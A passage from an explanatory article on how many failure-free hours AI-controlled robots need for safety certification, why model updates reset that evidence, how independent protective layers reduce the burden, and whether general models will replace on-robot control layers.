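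e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

One robot running day and night would need 342 years. A thousand robots would need about four months, or more than a year if they worked only ten-hour shifts on weekdays. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. For SIL 3, all these figures are ten times as large.

The best trials so far are much too short for this purpose. Even if BMW's robots had no dangerous failures in 1,250 hours, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that such failures happen less than once every 417 hours. RL-100, a robot policy that learned from demonstrations and then practice, completed all 1,000 test episodes and ran a juicing station in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failure. That is excellent for a robot, but the 1,000 episodes show only that it fails less than about three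 times in a thousand.

A large fleet can reach the necessary number of hours. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, or more than 6 million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. But the cars were in crashes, some of them serious, and the company changed the software repeatedly. This record is very good evidence about how the fleet compares with human drivers, but weaker evidence about the software version now on the road.

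A test shows how the tested version of a model behaves, so strictly speaking, each new version starts again at zero hours. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, and an operator would need almost 18,000 robots running around the clock to collect 3 million hours in that time. The count restarts even when the new version is better. In a project called CLIFT, researchers turned a robot's failures into new training examples for Google's small on-board VLA. After two rounds, the robot was nearly perfect at several precise tasks, but each round had produced a new model with no operating record.

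Requiring entirely new evidence may be too strict for a small change. Engineers can repeat a fixed set of tests on the new version and look for differences. If the change affects only the wording of reports to the operator, the old evidence about movement is still useful. But with a newly trained language model, it is hard to show that a change affects only one part of its behavior.

The result also applies only to conditions like those tested, and simulated hours count as evidence only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the dangerous situations.

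Splitting the system into layers makes the burden far lighter. Suppose the language model gives a dangerous command less than once in 100 hours, and a separate protective system misses fewer than one such command in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is

(1 / 100) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 in a million hours

Testing the model to that level takes 300 hours without a dangerous command, or about 12 days for one robot. Testing the protective system takes 30,000 dangerous commands without a miss. A test rig can generate these automatically, one every ten seconds, in three and a half days. Confidence in the combined figure is slightly lower than in either result alone, because either test could have passed by luck. After a model update, the operator has to repeat only the 300-hour test, as long as the new model doesn't produce new kinds of dangerous command.

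Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the protective system assumes that they fail independently. If both use the same camera, a glass wall can cause both to fail at once, and the calculated rate will be far too low. Giving the protective system its own distance sensor costs more, but it makes the calculation believable.

### Will general models take over?

Roboticists disagree about how much of this structure will remain as general models improve. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could well handle both reasoning and movement. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, expects greater and faster progress. According to 虎嗅网, he thinks robots may tidy rooms on instruction by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that GPT-7 could completely solve the problem of robot intelligence.

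Unitree is best known for its hardware, so it would gain from better models made by others. Zhu Zheng, who co-founded a company that builds specialised models of the physical world, said in September that language-model companies would very likely swallow such firms, leaving them a window of one or two years. Zhu's forecast is more striking because it goes against Zhu's interests.

The best argument for this view is that general models have begun to do things that seemed to require robot training. Xu Huazhe, who teaches at Tsinghua University and runs a robotics company, gave Astra a flower whose stem was split at the bottom and would not fit into a vase. Astra pinched the two halves together and pushed the stem in. Another Tsinghua team gave Astra a few demonstrations and added images from touch sensors in the gripper. Its success rate on a benchmark of contact tasks rose from 76.3 percent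 with vision alone to 93.8 percent. On one task, pulling out a stuck key, the rate rose from 30 to 90 percent because Astra could tell from the touch images which way the key was jammed. These results weaken the claim that language models can't learn to handle contact, but the experiments don't address the delay.

Delay is central to the opposing forecast by Zeyu Shen of Princeton, who doubts that Astra will take over everything in robotics and expects robots to need a small local model in case the internet connection fails. That reason holds even if the large model becomes very fast, because a connection that works 99.9 percent of the time is still down for about 43 minutes a month. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil has to be able to act safely during an outage.

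Chen Boyuan, another company founder, used GPT-6 to pick up a cup with a gripper and found that the task could take 40 minutes to an hour. Chen argues that robots need their own foundation models because a delay of 100 milliseconds, which goes unnoticed in a chat window, lasts about three control periods on a real robot. Astra takes 18.56 seconds per call, so it would have to be about 560 times faster to answer within one period. Jia Peng, co-founder of a robotics company, accepts that Astra has a general understanding of space but thinks productive use is three to five years away.

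Before Astra's release, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told Communications of the ACM that "language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." That is hard to reconcile with a language model's having since succeeded at inserting flowers and pulling out keys. Brooks also complained that nobody had deployed language models at scale, and that is still true of general models that choose a robot's movements.

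The two forecasts conflict less if "taking over" doesn't mean commanding every motor. Xu Huazhe compares the layer beneath Astra to a reflex, now that Astra can specify that the hand should move two centimetres to the right. On this view, general models will keep taking over work from VLAs, but a fast layer will stay on the robot. It is unclear whether that layer will be a trained model or a conventional controller, and it may depend on the task. Ordinary software can move a gripper two centimetres, but catching a slipping glass probably needs a fast learned skill.

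The local model may itself be derived from a large one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* already includes, alongside its larger models, a lightweight VLA that runs on the robot's own hardware. If small models keep matching what large ones could do a year or two earlier, a robot could eventually run a model as capable as today's Astra on board.

Many researchers seem to expect a mixture. 虎嗅网 reports an informal survey of more than 100 researchers at IROS, a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in autumn 2026. About a third agreed that robotics research was over, but the largest group saw large models as a tool.

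The local layer is easier to approve because a model stored on the robot, unlike a hosted one, changes only when the operator installs a new version. Until then, the hours it has run without a failure still count as evidence of its reliability. Even if general models become fast and skilled enough to control a robot alone, manufacturers will have good reason to keep a small, unchanging system on board that can stop the robot.
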